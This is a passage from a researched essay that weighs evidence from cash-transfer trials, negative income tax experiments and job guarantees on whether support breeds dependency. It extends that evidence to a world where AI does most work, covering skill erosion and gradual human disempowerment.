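The trial is a good test of whether money weakens a person's own belief in work over a few years, and it seems that it doesn't. The trial provides almost no evidence about what happens to a town where half the people have stopped working. The evidence on that still comes from the country surveys, with their 13 changes, and the Swedish claims.

The trial also shows why it is risky to infer beliefs from behaviour. Recipients' stated belief in work had, if anything, grown, even though they worked slightly less. An economist who saw only their hours might have blamed a weakening norm, but the fact that they could afford to work less is enough to explain the drop. Claims among younger Swedes may likewise have risen for other reasons, such as better information or worse health. Nor does a strong norm guarantee that people will take whatever work there is, since Dunn and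 Saunders's unemployed respondents could accept a duty to look for work and still refuse particular jobs.

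## What people do when given money without conditions

The OpenResearch recipients still valued work but did slightly less of it. An unconditional payment is a good way to measure the income effect, which is how much less people work simply because they have more money. The payment doesn't shrink as they earn, so it has no substitution effect, whereas AFDC combined the two.

American researchers tested something close to this in the 1970s, although those payments did shrink as people earned.

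### The negative income tax trials

In 1968 the federal government began a series of four trials of a negative income tax, the guaranteed minimum income that Friedman had proposed. The largest started in Seattle and Denver in 1970 and enrolled about 4,800 families, more than the other three combined. A lottery gave about half of these families a guaranteed income for three or five years (Price and Song 2017, *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*). In 2013 dollars, a family of four with no other income received $17,600, $22,200 or $25,900 a year, depending on its group. The programme took back between 50 and 80 cents of each dollar the family earned. At the 50-cent rate, a family with the middle guarantee that earned $10,000 ended up with 22,200 + 10,000 − 5,000 = $27,200. The other families could still claim AFDC and food stamps, so the trial compared a generous benefit with a less generous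 one.

Adults with the guarantee worked about 12 percent fewer hours while it lasted, mostly because they spent longer between jobs. They received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the control group and earned about $1,600 less. Part of the drop in earnings was underreporting, because families could get larger payments by hiding what they earned. Adjusting for this reduces the drop to about $1,000. Families with larger guarantees or five years of payments generally cut back on work more, but how quickly payments shrank as earnings rose made no clear difference.

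The trial also became notorious because Black and white couples with the guarantee seemed about 40 percent more likely to split up. Murray cited the trials as evidence that welfare undermines the family. Economists who reanalyzed the data for a 1986 conference co-sponsored by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found no consistent support for a large increase in break-ups, but they mostly confirmed that recipients worked less.

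### Forty years later

In the two years after the three-year payments ended, the adults who had received them worked and earned about as much as the control group, which suggested that the payments had not created a trap. Price and Song reopened the question by following the families' earnings up to 2013. The surviving data contained no names, so they matched the birthdays of each family's children to official birth records. They found 45 percent of the parents and 59 percent of the children in families with at least two children.

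The parents who had received the guarantee earned about $1,800 (7 percent) less per year than the control group over those decades, and were 3.3 percentage points less likely to work in a given year. Most of the loss came between the ages of 50 and 60. For each extra dollar of benefits they received in the 1970s, they lost about three dollars of lifetime earnings.

Price and Song suggest that people may have saved some of the money and retired earlier. But savings can hardly explain all of the lost pay, since a dollar saved can't replace three dollars of pay. Price and Song (2018) later pointed to changes of occupation as a possible cause. Their *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (2025) supports this with evidence that, soon after the three-year payments ended, former recipients were in occupations that required somewhat less reasoning, mathematics and language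 than those of the control group.

The appendix also compares answers to 16 questions about work, such as whether heads of household have a moral duty to work full time. The only clear change was that men with the guarantee agreed more strongly that a man who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. So any lasting damage from the payments probably came through people's careers rather than through a weaker belief in work.

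This is the best evidence that a few years of support can harm someone's prospects long afterwards, but it has several weaknesses. Before the trial, the recipients in Seattle already earned about $1,400 a year less than the control group. Price and Song adjusted for this and got similar results from Denver alone, though with a wider margin of error. The timing is also odd for a trap, because there was no effect in the first two years and most of it appeared when people were nearing retirement. Former recipients were 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, but not significantly more likely to get them. And because the guarantee shrank as people earned more, we can't tell from the trial whether payments that didn't depend on earnings would have had the same effect.

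The children did neither better nor worse. Price and Song can rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in the share who applied for disability benefits, or of more than 1.9 percentage points in the chance of working in a given year. The children had three or five years in which they could have learned to depend on public money. Price and Song note that the result fits the Norwegian finding that children respond to what they learn about a particular benefit, since knowing about a temporary trial did not help them claim disability insurance. But many control families also drew benefits, so the trial tested how a more generous benefit affects children, not how growing up with any benefit affects them.

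### A thousand dollars a month

The OpenResearch trial avoided the complication of benefit withdrawal. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports how it affected work. Sam Altman, who helped to fund the trial, had called for such pilots in case new technology displaced workers. The trial recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Chicago and Dallas and in nearby smaller towns and rural counties. Their household incomes averaged $29,900 a year, and 58 percent had a job. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, which raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which probably helped to keep them answering surveys.

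Vivalt and colleagues got answers from 97 percent of participants halfway through and 96 percent near the end, and checked many of the answers against employers' reports to the state. The table gives the main results, averaged over the period with more weight on the later years.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Participant's hours of work per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
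| Hours per week, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, not counting the payments | about $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 |

Partners cut their working hours by about as much as participants did. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

Most of the fall in work came from more people having no main job, and little of it came from people dropping a second one. Nearly half of the participants with jobs had said at the start that they would prefer different hours, so many probably couldn't cut an hour or two a week and had to choose between working their usual shifts and not working at all. Periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the control group's 7.8 months.

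Recipients mostly spent the extra time on leisure. Supporters of cash payments had hoped they would use it to train, look after their children or hold out for a better job. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job, but they sent fewer applications, and the jobs they held were no better. Their average wage was 13 cents an hour lower than the control group's, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients had more ideas for businesses, but there is no clear evidence that they started more.

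The results for the youngest recipients can be read more favourably. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from a think tank that supports more generous benefits, argues that people in their twenties worked just under two hours a week less and spent most of that time on education, while those aged 30 to 40 showed no detectable change in employment. Vivalt and colleagues see the same pattern and find it plausible, but the gains in education are generally too small to distinguish from chance, and nobody has yet found that they lead to higher earnings.

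Recipients were happier and more satisfied with their lives in the first year. By the second year the difference was no longer significant, and by the third it had disappeared. They still had more free time and more money to spend than the control group, so they may have got used to both.

### Why working less is not yet a trap

Suppose a waitress quits her job because $1,000 a month, added to her partner's wage, is enough to live on. When the payments stop, she finds a similar job at similar pay. She has worked less, and the government may have collected less tax, but she is no more likely to need support than if she had never received the payments. The payments become a trap only if employers now turn her down or offer her less because of the gap in her work record, or if she no longer looks for work.

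The fall in work grew over the three years. This could mean that recipients were slowly losing their attachment to jobs, but people also need time to rearrange their lives, and some would have waited for a contract to end or a partner to change shifts. In the final year, recipients did more to look for work and the gap began to narrow. This suggests that many were planning for the end of the payments, much as families in Florida had saved their months of welfare.

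The best test is the period after the last payment, in October 2023. In the state records, recipients were still less likely than the control group to have a job and still earned less, but the gaps were smaller than during the trial and no longer statistically significant. The follow-up is short and covers only people whose records Vivalt and colleagues could match, so the results are consistent with either a full recovery or some lasting loss. Most participants have agreed to let researchers use their records for 30 years, so researchers should eventually be able to compare the results with the late losses in Seattle and Denver.

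People also disagree about whether working less is a bad result. Kasy and Lehner's *Welfare for the 21st century* gives the economists' argument that if people choose what is best for them, extra money can't make them worse off, because they could always carry on as before. Adding a condition can only take options away. Vivalt and colleagues similarly read the extra leisure as a sign of how much people value their time. The cost to others was small, about 4 cents in lost tax for each dollar paid.

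Critics of welfare argue that people may choose what pays now without foreseeing how a few years out of work will harm them, like Harold and Phyllis, the hypothetical couple in Charles Murray's *Losing Ground*.

### Two readings of the American pilots

OpenResearch's trial was one of many. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots in the United States since 2017, which paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 chose recipients at random and published results for employment. In those 30, cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four that paid at least 500 people, it lowered the share by an average of 3.2 points.

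Individual trials' results for employment range from a fall of 18.9 percentage points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. Much of this spread is probably chance, because half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer. If 150 people get the cash, 175 don't, and about half of each group would have a job anyway, the two groups' employment rates will differ by 11 points or more in about one trial in twenty, even if the cash does nothing. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, that threshold falls to about 4 points.

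A simple average also gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Weighting each trial by its number of recipients changes the average from Corinth and Mayhew's figures from +0.8 points to about −0.4.

But chance should lower the results of small trials as often as it raises them, so it probably isn't the only reason they look better than the large ones. Dropout can also distort results. Corinth and Mayhew found that trials lost 37 percent of their participants on average, and the largest one, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each group have a job, and ten jobless recipients stop answering the surveys. The recipients' employment rate then appears to be 50 out of 90, or 56 percent, and the cash appears to have raised employment by 6 points when it had no effect. If recipients with jobs are too busy to reply, the cash appears to have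 lowered employment instead. An earlier review, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries* (2024), rated 21 of 27 studies at high risk of bias for this reason.

Nearly all of the pilots also relied on surveys alone. In the OpenResearch trial, employment fell by 2.3 percentage points according to the surveys and 6.6 according to state records. The records miss some freelance and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into it. If surveys elsewhere have the same problem, the small trials make cash look better for employment than it is.

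The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programmes with relevant findings. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the first pilots, while Corinth and Mayhew work for AEI, a free-market think tank. These affiliations matter less here than what each side counts as an effect.

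Many of the Economic Security Project's figures compare the same people before and after they received cash. In a Seattle pilot, for instance, employment among recipients rose from 37 to 66 percent, but without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise the cash caused. People often sign up for help when things are going badly, and many would have found work anyway, as the control group in the Canadian welfare trial did. American unemployment had also reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, and the recovery was bringing people back to work whether or not they received cash.

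The two sides describe the same pilot in Ithaca, New York, differently. The Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among recipients rose by 10 points over the year. Corinth and Mayhew find no effect on employment, because they count any job, including part-time work, and compare recipients with the control group. Both findings can be right, since some recipients may have moved from part-time to full-time work without any change in how many had a job.

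The Economic Security Project argues that recipients who worked less usually gave up a second or third job to spend time with their families, and cites single parents in the OpenResearch trial. That may be true of those parents, but across the whole trial most of the fall in work came from main jobs, and time spent on childcare hardly changed.

The Economic Security Project may still be right that cash helps some of the poorest recipients work. A payment can cover a car repair or a child care deposit, and Corinth and Mayhew find somewhat better employment effects in pilots whose participants had lower incomes. In the OpenResearch trial, too, income fell less among people who had started below the poverty line. But recipients there didn't report fewer obstacles to working, so removing obstacles doesn't seem to be the main way the cash helped.

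### Cash in Germany, jobs in Marienthal

A German pilot paid just over 100 people 1,200 euros a month for three years from 2021. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) found that recipients were as likely to have a job as the control group, and no more likely to leave one. Recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work, though this could be chance, and slightly more of them enrolled in training or education. With so few recipients, the study could easily have missed a fall in employment as small as the American one.

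Kasy, who helped run the German pilot, and Lehner report large improvements in recipients' mental health, sense of purpose and life satisfaction, and much of this lasted after the payments ended. They think the American gains were weaker because people need generous and predictable payments to change their lives. That explains the results of some smaller pilots, but OpenResearch's payments were also large and guaranteed for three years. A better explanation may be that the German recipients had fewer disadvantages to begin with.

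Kasy and Lehner expect a job to do more good than cash for the long-term unemployed. They evaluated a scheme in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian town that includes Marienthal, where researchers in the 1930s saw unemployed families lose their sense of time. The scheme gave any resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months a short period of preparation and then a guaranteed job. Almost everyone who got an offer accepted it.

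Participants gained a daily routine, social contact, recognition and a sense of shared purpose, which the villagers of the 1930s had lost along with their factory. During the programme, each eligible person worked about 555 more days, some of them in ordinary jobs or self-employment. The scheme cost the government about 220 euros per participant a month after subtracting savings on benefits and extra tax revenue, and participants' incomes rose by about 153 euros.

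Kasy and Lehner compared the town with a weighted mix of similar Austrian towns and found that people newly out of work left unemployment faster there, even though a guarantee might have encouraged them to wait out the nine months. They also saw no sign that the new jobs had displaced existing ones, as Wilson had worried workfare would.

The high take-up in Austria suggests that long unemployment does not destroy the wish to work. Only a third of the Canadian parents took up a generous supplement when they had to find a full-time job themselves, but nearly all of the Austrians accepted a guaranteed job. This supports Wilson's view that people would take jobs if any were within reach. Mead could reply that people who expect employers to reject them would also accept a guaranteed job, because it removes the chance of failing. On either explanation, the Austrians were still willing to work,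 though it is less clear how they would have done in ordinary jobs after the guarantee ended.

### Payments that last, and payments to everyone

Recipients in a three-year trial know that they will soon need their wages again. Someone who is sure of $1,000 a month for life could leave a job for good, choose an easier career or never train for a demanding one. In the Seattle and Denver trials, people with five years of payments cut back on work more than those with three, which hints at this effect. Officials also told about 150 families that their payments would last twenty years, but ended the payments much sooner. Price and Song report few significant differences between these families and the others, but 150 families are too few to show a modest difference.

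The OpenResearch recipients' spending suggests that the trial may be a better guide to permanent payments than economists would expect. Recipients saved almost nothing, as if the payments would continue. According to standard theory, people spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives, so recipients should have saved about 90 percent of the money and spent only about $95 more a month. They may have thought about their jobs differently, however, because giving up a good job is harder to undo than a month's spending.

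Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly all residents for decades, with no end date. Corinth and Mayhew describe two studies of its effect on work. One, by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, found no effect on employment. The other found that a 10 percent rise in income from the dividend would reduce work by up to 1.5 percent among men and 1.8 percent among married women. These findings differ little in practice because the dividend is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, or about 5 percent of the income of someone earning $30,000. By the second study's highest figure for men, such a person would work about 20 minutes less in a 40-hour week, which researchers could easily miss. Alaska's experience is evidence that a permanent payment too small to live on doesn't drive people out of work.

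Lottery prizes can be large enough to live on. In a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite, American winners cut their earnings by about 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, while household income in the OpenResearch trial fell by 28 cents per dollar given. The comparison is rough because most winners get a lump sum, and researchers have to assume how many years they will spread it over. Still, it suggests that people give up more work when they have enough money to last.

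In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in some poor villages a small income for twelve years. Economists who visited about two years after the payments began found no overall fall in work, though many people had left wage jobs to run small businesses. GiveDirectly's own review of long-term studies of cash in poor countries reports that they often find lasting gains in earnings, work or education, but most of these studies looked at cash with conditions. Its ten-year follow-up of Kenyan families who received unconditional cash is still to come. A villager who couldn't previously afford a sewing machine or stock for a stall may work more after getting cash, because she can buy what she needs to work. This reason applies less to an American who already has a bank account and a warehouse job.

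The Kenyan villages are also unusual because everyone in them is paid. The OpenResearch payments led about 40 people to stop working across two large metropolitan areas and the counties around them, too few for any employer to notice. If a whole country's low-paid workers cut back by the same proportion, employers might raise wages or offer more flexible hours, and some people would return to work. The government would also have to raise taxes to fund the payments, which could lead others to work less. A trial that gives outside money to 1,000 people can't show either effect.

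Norms could make the effect of a universal payment larger still. Suppose that cash leads 4 percent of people to stop working for their own reasons, and that each additional 1 percent of people out of work makes it acceptable enough for another half a percent to stop. The first 4 percent bring in 2 percent more, who bring in another 1 percent, and so on. If *a* is the direct effect and *m* is the strength of the influence, the total *x* is

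*x* = *a* + *mx*, so *x* = *a*/(1 − *m*).

If *a* is 4 and *m* is 0.5, the total is 8 percent, twice what a trial would find. If *m* is 0.8, the total is 20 percent. A trial with scattered recipients measures only *a*, because nearly everyone they know is still working. Ljunge estimated that older people's example accounted for half of younger generations' higher demand for benefits in Sweden, which suggests that *m* is above zero for sick pay. Nobody has been able to measure *m* for a basic income large enough to live on.

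## What the evidence can and cannot predict about a superintelligent provider

In 2026 the idea of paying everyone enough to live on returned to American politics, because some people building AI expect machines to do most paid work soon. On 17 April Elon Musk called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He expected no inflation because machines would produce so much. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reprints the post and argues against it. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Musk also expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years.

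Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helped to fund the OpenResearch trial, but on 30 April he told an interviewer that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now prefers "collective ownership" of computing power or company shares, Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats lasting income support as a fallback in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants governments to slow job losses first, for example with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. He thinks a large part of the workforce will need long-term support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. He considers meaning, purpose and agency more important than money in the end, but doubts that policy can supply them.

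Critics of welfare have made the old charge of dependency against universal basic income (UBI). After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Bandoch and Corinth (2026), in *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity*, urged them to reject UBI as a costly entitlement that would weaken incentives to work. Richards, in *Why universal basic income is still a bad idea*, goes further and expects it to trap millions in "dependency and purposelessness". He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said UBI would make people "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

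The larger cash trials support a modest version of the warning about incentives. Richards's warning is about character, and it relies on the example of someone with an addiction whom an extra $10,000 would tempt into idleness. He also argues that new technology has always created new jobs, as when American farm employment fell from 41 percent of the workforce to under 2 percent. If new jobs keep appearing, a basic income might draw people away from work they could have had. If they don't, withholding a basic income won't give people the "earned success" that Richards wants to protect.

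In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bostrom asks what would become of people if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, went well. He calls the resulting world "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity but share things out fairly. Bostrom also supposes that people could reshape human nature at will, in which case lost motivation couldn't trap anyone who wanted it back.

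The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more worried. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he fears that people will stop learning how their civilisation works once machines can run it for them. He points to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine meets everyone's needs until it breaks down and nobody knows how to repair it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in his essays on "fun theory" (2008–2009) that if a benevolent superintelligence kept stepping in to improve people's lives, their own choices would hardly matter. He suggested that it might do better to change the background conditions of life and then leave people to run their own lives.

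These writers think people could depend on a superintelligent provider for income, for skills they no longer practise, or for decisions they no longer make. Welfare research is almost entirely about income.

### Which traps would survive

Whether the proposed traps would carry over depends on how much work is left for people.

| Mechanism | Many people still have jobs | Hardly any job requires a person |
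|---|---|---|
| Benefit withdrawal | Disappears if everyone gets the payment, but remains if only jobless people do | Disappears, because there are no wages to set against the payment |
| Lost job skills | Could grow, if people spend longer out of work | No longer affects income |
| Employers' suspicion | Weakens, because many good workers have gaps in their records | Disappears along with most employers |
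| Lost confidence | Could grow, if more applicants face rejection | Changes form, because nobody is applying |
| Easier repeat claims | Disappears if payments arrive automatically | Disappears if payments arrive automatically |
| Eroding norms | Could grow a great deal | Does little economic harm |
| Weaker upbringing | Could grow, a generation later | Does little economic harm |

Benefit withdrawal disappears only if the payment is universal, and cost will push governments to restrict it. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. Amodei has in mind support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", so officials would have to decide who qualifies, and people might lose the support by finding a job. In a 2024 commentary for AEI, Corinth argued that phasing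 out a benefit reduces work far more than giving the same cash to everyone. This counts against basic income's likely substitutes as much as against basic income. A programme for workers displaced by AI could recreate the trap Ellwood described in 1989.

Norms are harder to judge. In the simplest model by Lindbeck and his colleagues, people who take a job give up the benefit. With a universal payment they keep it, so the payment drops out of the comparison. What they give up is free time. Let *v* be the value in money that a person puts on that time, *w* the wage, *t* the tax rate and *x* the share of people who don't work. If *s*(*x*) is the discomfort of being one of them, a person works when

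(1 − *t*)*w* > *v* − *s*(*x*).

This has the same form as the original condition, with *v* in place of the benefit. So a universal payment doesn't remove the norm trap. A large one could make it worse, because people usually value their free time more as they get richer.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that after-tax wages run evenly from 0 to 100 and *v* is 50. The discomfort is 40 if under 25 percent of people are out of work, and 10 otherwise. With a strong norm, only the 10 percent who would earn less than 10 stay out of work. Now suppose that competition from AI pushes wages down to a range of 0 to 40. A quarter of people would then earn less than 10. When they stop working, the discomfort drops to 10, so everyone who would earn less than 40 stops too, and that now includes the whole population. If wages later return to their old range, 40 percent of people stay out of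 work instead of 10.

As before, the example depends on a sudden drop in discomfort, which nobody has shown to exist. It also treats the collapse as a loss. A work norm is useful mainly because people who don't work live off those who do. If machines produce nearly everything, society loses little when the norm disappears, though people may have trouble finding another source of purpose.

The upbringing model by Lindbeck and Nyberg gives a starker result. In the earlier example, a parent had an income of 3, the child earned 2 after success and 1 after failure, and the parent instilled some shame about failing because a failed child needed more help. If each receives a further 10, the parent has 13 and the child has at least 11, even after failing. The parent cares three-quarters as much about the child's welfare as about their own, and so wants the child to have three-quarters of what the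 parent has, or 9.75. The child already has more than that, so the parent gives nothing in either case. The child's failure now costs the parent nothing, and by the model's logic the parent stops instilling shame. Real parents would lose this financial reason to want hard-working children, though they have other reasons.

A universal payment might also harm self-respect less than welfare has. For *‘Seen’, ‘Respected’ and ‘Empowered’*, Mathur (2026) spent two years studying a universal pilot in South Indian slums, where recipients reported more recognition, stronger relationships and more control over their lives. The way the organisers described the payments was an important part of this. One would expect such a result from Fraser and Gordon's account of stigma. But the recipients were poor people in a working city, with plenty of uses for a little more money.

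The Austrian village of Marienthal is a closer match for people whose work nobody wants any more. Almost everyone there lost their job when the factory closed, so nobody had to see it as a personal failure, yet they still lost their sense of time and purpose. They were also very poor. A rich provider could prevent the poverty, but it couldn't so easily replace the timetable, the company and the feeling of being useful. The recent job guarantee in the same town restored much of this, which supports the proposal by Casar, a Democratic congressman, to tax AI and spend the money on creating jobs. Amodei answers that people still devote their lives to chess and mountain climbing, though machines can do both better. That is true of enthusiasts, but nobody knows whether it would be true of most people.

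### How far the numbers stretch

Most of the causal estimates come from people at the margin of a programme. The Norwegian judges affected outcomes for applicants whose cases could have gone either way, and the AFDC estimates rest on mothers who claimed because their state paid more. A superintelligent provider would also support surgeons, engineers and people who love their jobs. Even in small trials, the effect depends a good deal on who receives the money. The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* points out that people who are hardly working and get small grants usually work more, while people who have full-time jobs and get larger grants often work less.

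The sums of money also differ greatly. *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the OpenResearch trial, notes that $1,000 a month for three years makes a person slightly less than $36,000 richer, whereas the same payment for life makes them "radically richer, and also radically safer". At an interest rate of 3 percent above inflation, fifty years of these payments are worth about $309,000 today, more than eight times as much. Corinth also argues that short trials probably understate the effect of a permanent national policy (reprinted in The Patriot Post, 2024). He is probably right, though the OpenResearch recipients spent as if the money would last.

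Predicting the effects of larger payments requires extrapolating further from the data. Households in that trial gave up about 28 cents of other income for each dollar they received. If that rate held at every payment size, a household earning $29,900, the average at the start, would stop earning once the payment reached about $107,000 a year. At the 52 cents that researchers estimated for American lottery winners, it would stop at $57,500. Musk's "high income" could be above both figures. But neither rate is likely to hold for payments that large, because some people would keep working for reasons other than money, and others would quit at much smaller payments.

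In all these studies, most other people went on working. They paid the taxes, kept up the norm of working and gave recipients a working life to return to. The provider was an agency with a tight budget, which made mistakes and answered to voters. In the later model by Lindbeck and his colleagues, voters hold benefits down because they foresee rising taxes. If profits from AI paid for everything, that reason for restraint would weaken or disappear.

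A superintelligent provider might also be much better at helping people than any welfare office. Canadian single parents who got up to three years of job coaching were still earning more than those who got none well into the second decade. An AI could give everyone a patient, well-informed coach. It could also do the task itself whenever someone asked, which would be quicker and probably more popular. We can't predict from the welfare evidence whether people would choose to be coached or to have the task done for them.

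### Skills that nobody practises

A welfare payment replaces a wage, while a superintelligent provider could also do tasks such as cooking, writing and medical diagnosis. People on benefits may lose job skills because they are out of work, but people who use AI may lose skills while still employed. There is direct evidence on whether using AI erodes skills, although it comes from tools much weaker than a superintelligence.

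*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Randomised trials generally find that doctors detect more adenomas while using such AI. Both results can be true, and together they describe a dependency trap for competence, in which the tool improves doctors' work while they use it but makes them worse at working without it.

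Experiments with students suggest that the design of the tool matters. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group on practice problems, but 17 percent worse on an exam without it. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice but only about as well as the control group in the exam, so the hints prevented most of the harm without producing a lasting gain.

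*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) does report a gain from a trial at Harvard, where physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. The students took the test soon after the lesson, so the trial is weaker evidence about what they remembered later.

Some people in these studies got less practice, but none of the studies found that people had lost the will to learn or work. People may also never acquire a skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people and firms will stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it can do the job. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make automation more attractive. Similarly, Hartley and colleagues suggested that the daughters of AFDC recipients may have prepared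 less for a career because they expected to be able to claim welfare.

Losing a skill often does no harm. Most people can't make their own clothes, but they manage because others can. Losing a skill becomes dangerous if nobody can do without the provider and the provider may fail, as in Forster's story. People also need some skills to notice when the provider is wrong. For example, a doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma can't tell when the AI has missed one.

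Relying on a provider to make decisions is even further from anything welfare researchers have measured. The nearest parallel is the caseworker's power over mothers on AFDC, which the welfare rights movement wanted to curb by giving the mothers a firmer right to the money. Such a right wouldn't help much with Yudkowsky's problem. The provider he describes takes over decisions because it decides better than people do, and people may gladly hand decisions over one at a time.

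### A trap that needs no change in character

People could keep their skills, their confidence and their belief in work and still have no power over the provider. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments now serve people partly because they can't run without them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Workers can strike, consumers can take their money elsewhere, and a government funded by workers' taxes has reason to listen to them.

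People can lose power without any AI seizing it. If AI can do the work better, companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't, and income no longer goes mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to represent its citizens. The growing companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change.

A basic income may not prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well on redistribution or capital but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy. The Economist, quoted in The Sling, similarly warned in May 2026 that humans could become "uneconomical", like horses after the car.

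In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025), who teaches the governance of AI, thinks a job makes people secure because others depend on them, whereas whoever pays a basic income can "just cut off the spigot". Conservatives have the same fear about the state. MacIntyre, a commentator at The Blaze, writes that "every payment can become a point of pressure".

People lose their leverage because AI replaces their labour, and they would lose it even if they received no payment. The payment makes them dependent only if the promise of it leads them to accept being replaced, or to give up other kinds of power in return. Liu raises a similar concern in *Beyond Redistribution*, objecting that technology executives who promote basic income portray job losses as inevitable and leave control over technology and production as concentrated as before.

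One reply to Kulveit and colleagues comes from the history of welfare. Retired Americans don't work, yet their public pensions gained value in the 1970s while AFDC and food stamps lost value. Neither pensioners nor welfare recipients had much labour to withhold, but pensioners had votes and the sympathy of workers who expected to retire one day, while mothers on AFDC had few allies. Under a universal income every voter would be a recipient, so recipients should have even more political weight than pensioners do. Alaskans have likewise kept their oil dividend for decades, though oil production employs very few of them.

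This shows that people can defend an income without working for it. But the pensioners, the mothers and the Alaskans all lived in a country that depended on other people's work, under a government that needed those people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether votes would still count if the government needed nobody, which no welfare programme has tested.

Ownership might give people a firmer claim than a benefit. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in growth driven by AI (Fortune, 2026). Shareholders can sue if a company withholds their dividend, which is more than most benefit recipients could do before the 1960s. But a court order protects them only if the government is willing to enforce it. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Musk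 that money might not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Altman warned in August that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their voice.

A more hopeful reply is that a superintelligence might look after people even if they had no hold over it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that such AIs would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping people comfortable would take very little of the AIs' resources, so slight goodwill might be enough. People would then live well but never get more than a tiny share of the universe's resources, or any real say in how the rest is used. A commenter on the essay calls this balance very fragile, because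 slightly less goodwill could mean extinction and slightly more could mean shared power. The outcome depends on what future AIs will value, which data on welfare recipients cannot predict.

### Forecasts, with rough odds

The evidence supports some forecasts much better than others. The odds below are judgements, not calculations. The first four forecasts assume that many jobs still exist.

| Forecast | Rough odds |
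|---|---|
| A universal payment large enough to live on reduces paid work | 9 in 10 |
| Lifelong payments of $1,000 a month reduce employment by more than the 4 points in the OpenResearch trial | 7 in 10 |
| Support that people lose when they find a job keeps more of them out of work than the same payment to everyone | 17 in 20 |
| Most people who have lived on generous support for a few years accept a decent job if someone offers them one | 4 in 5 |
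| The belief that people should work weakens clearly within a generation | 1 in 2 |
| Free provision makes most people passive, over and above the effect of losing their work | 1 in 10 |
| People get worse at tasks that they hand over to AI completely | 9 in 10 |

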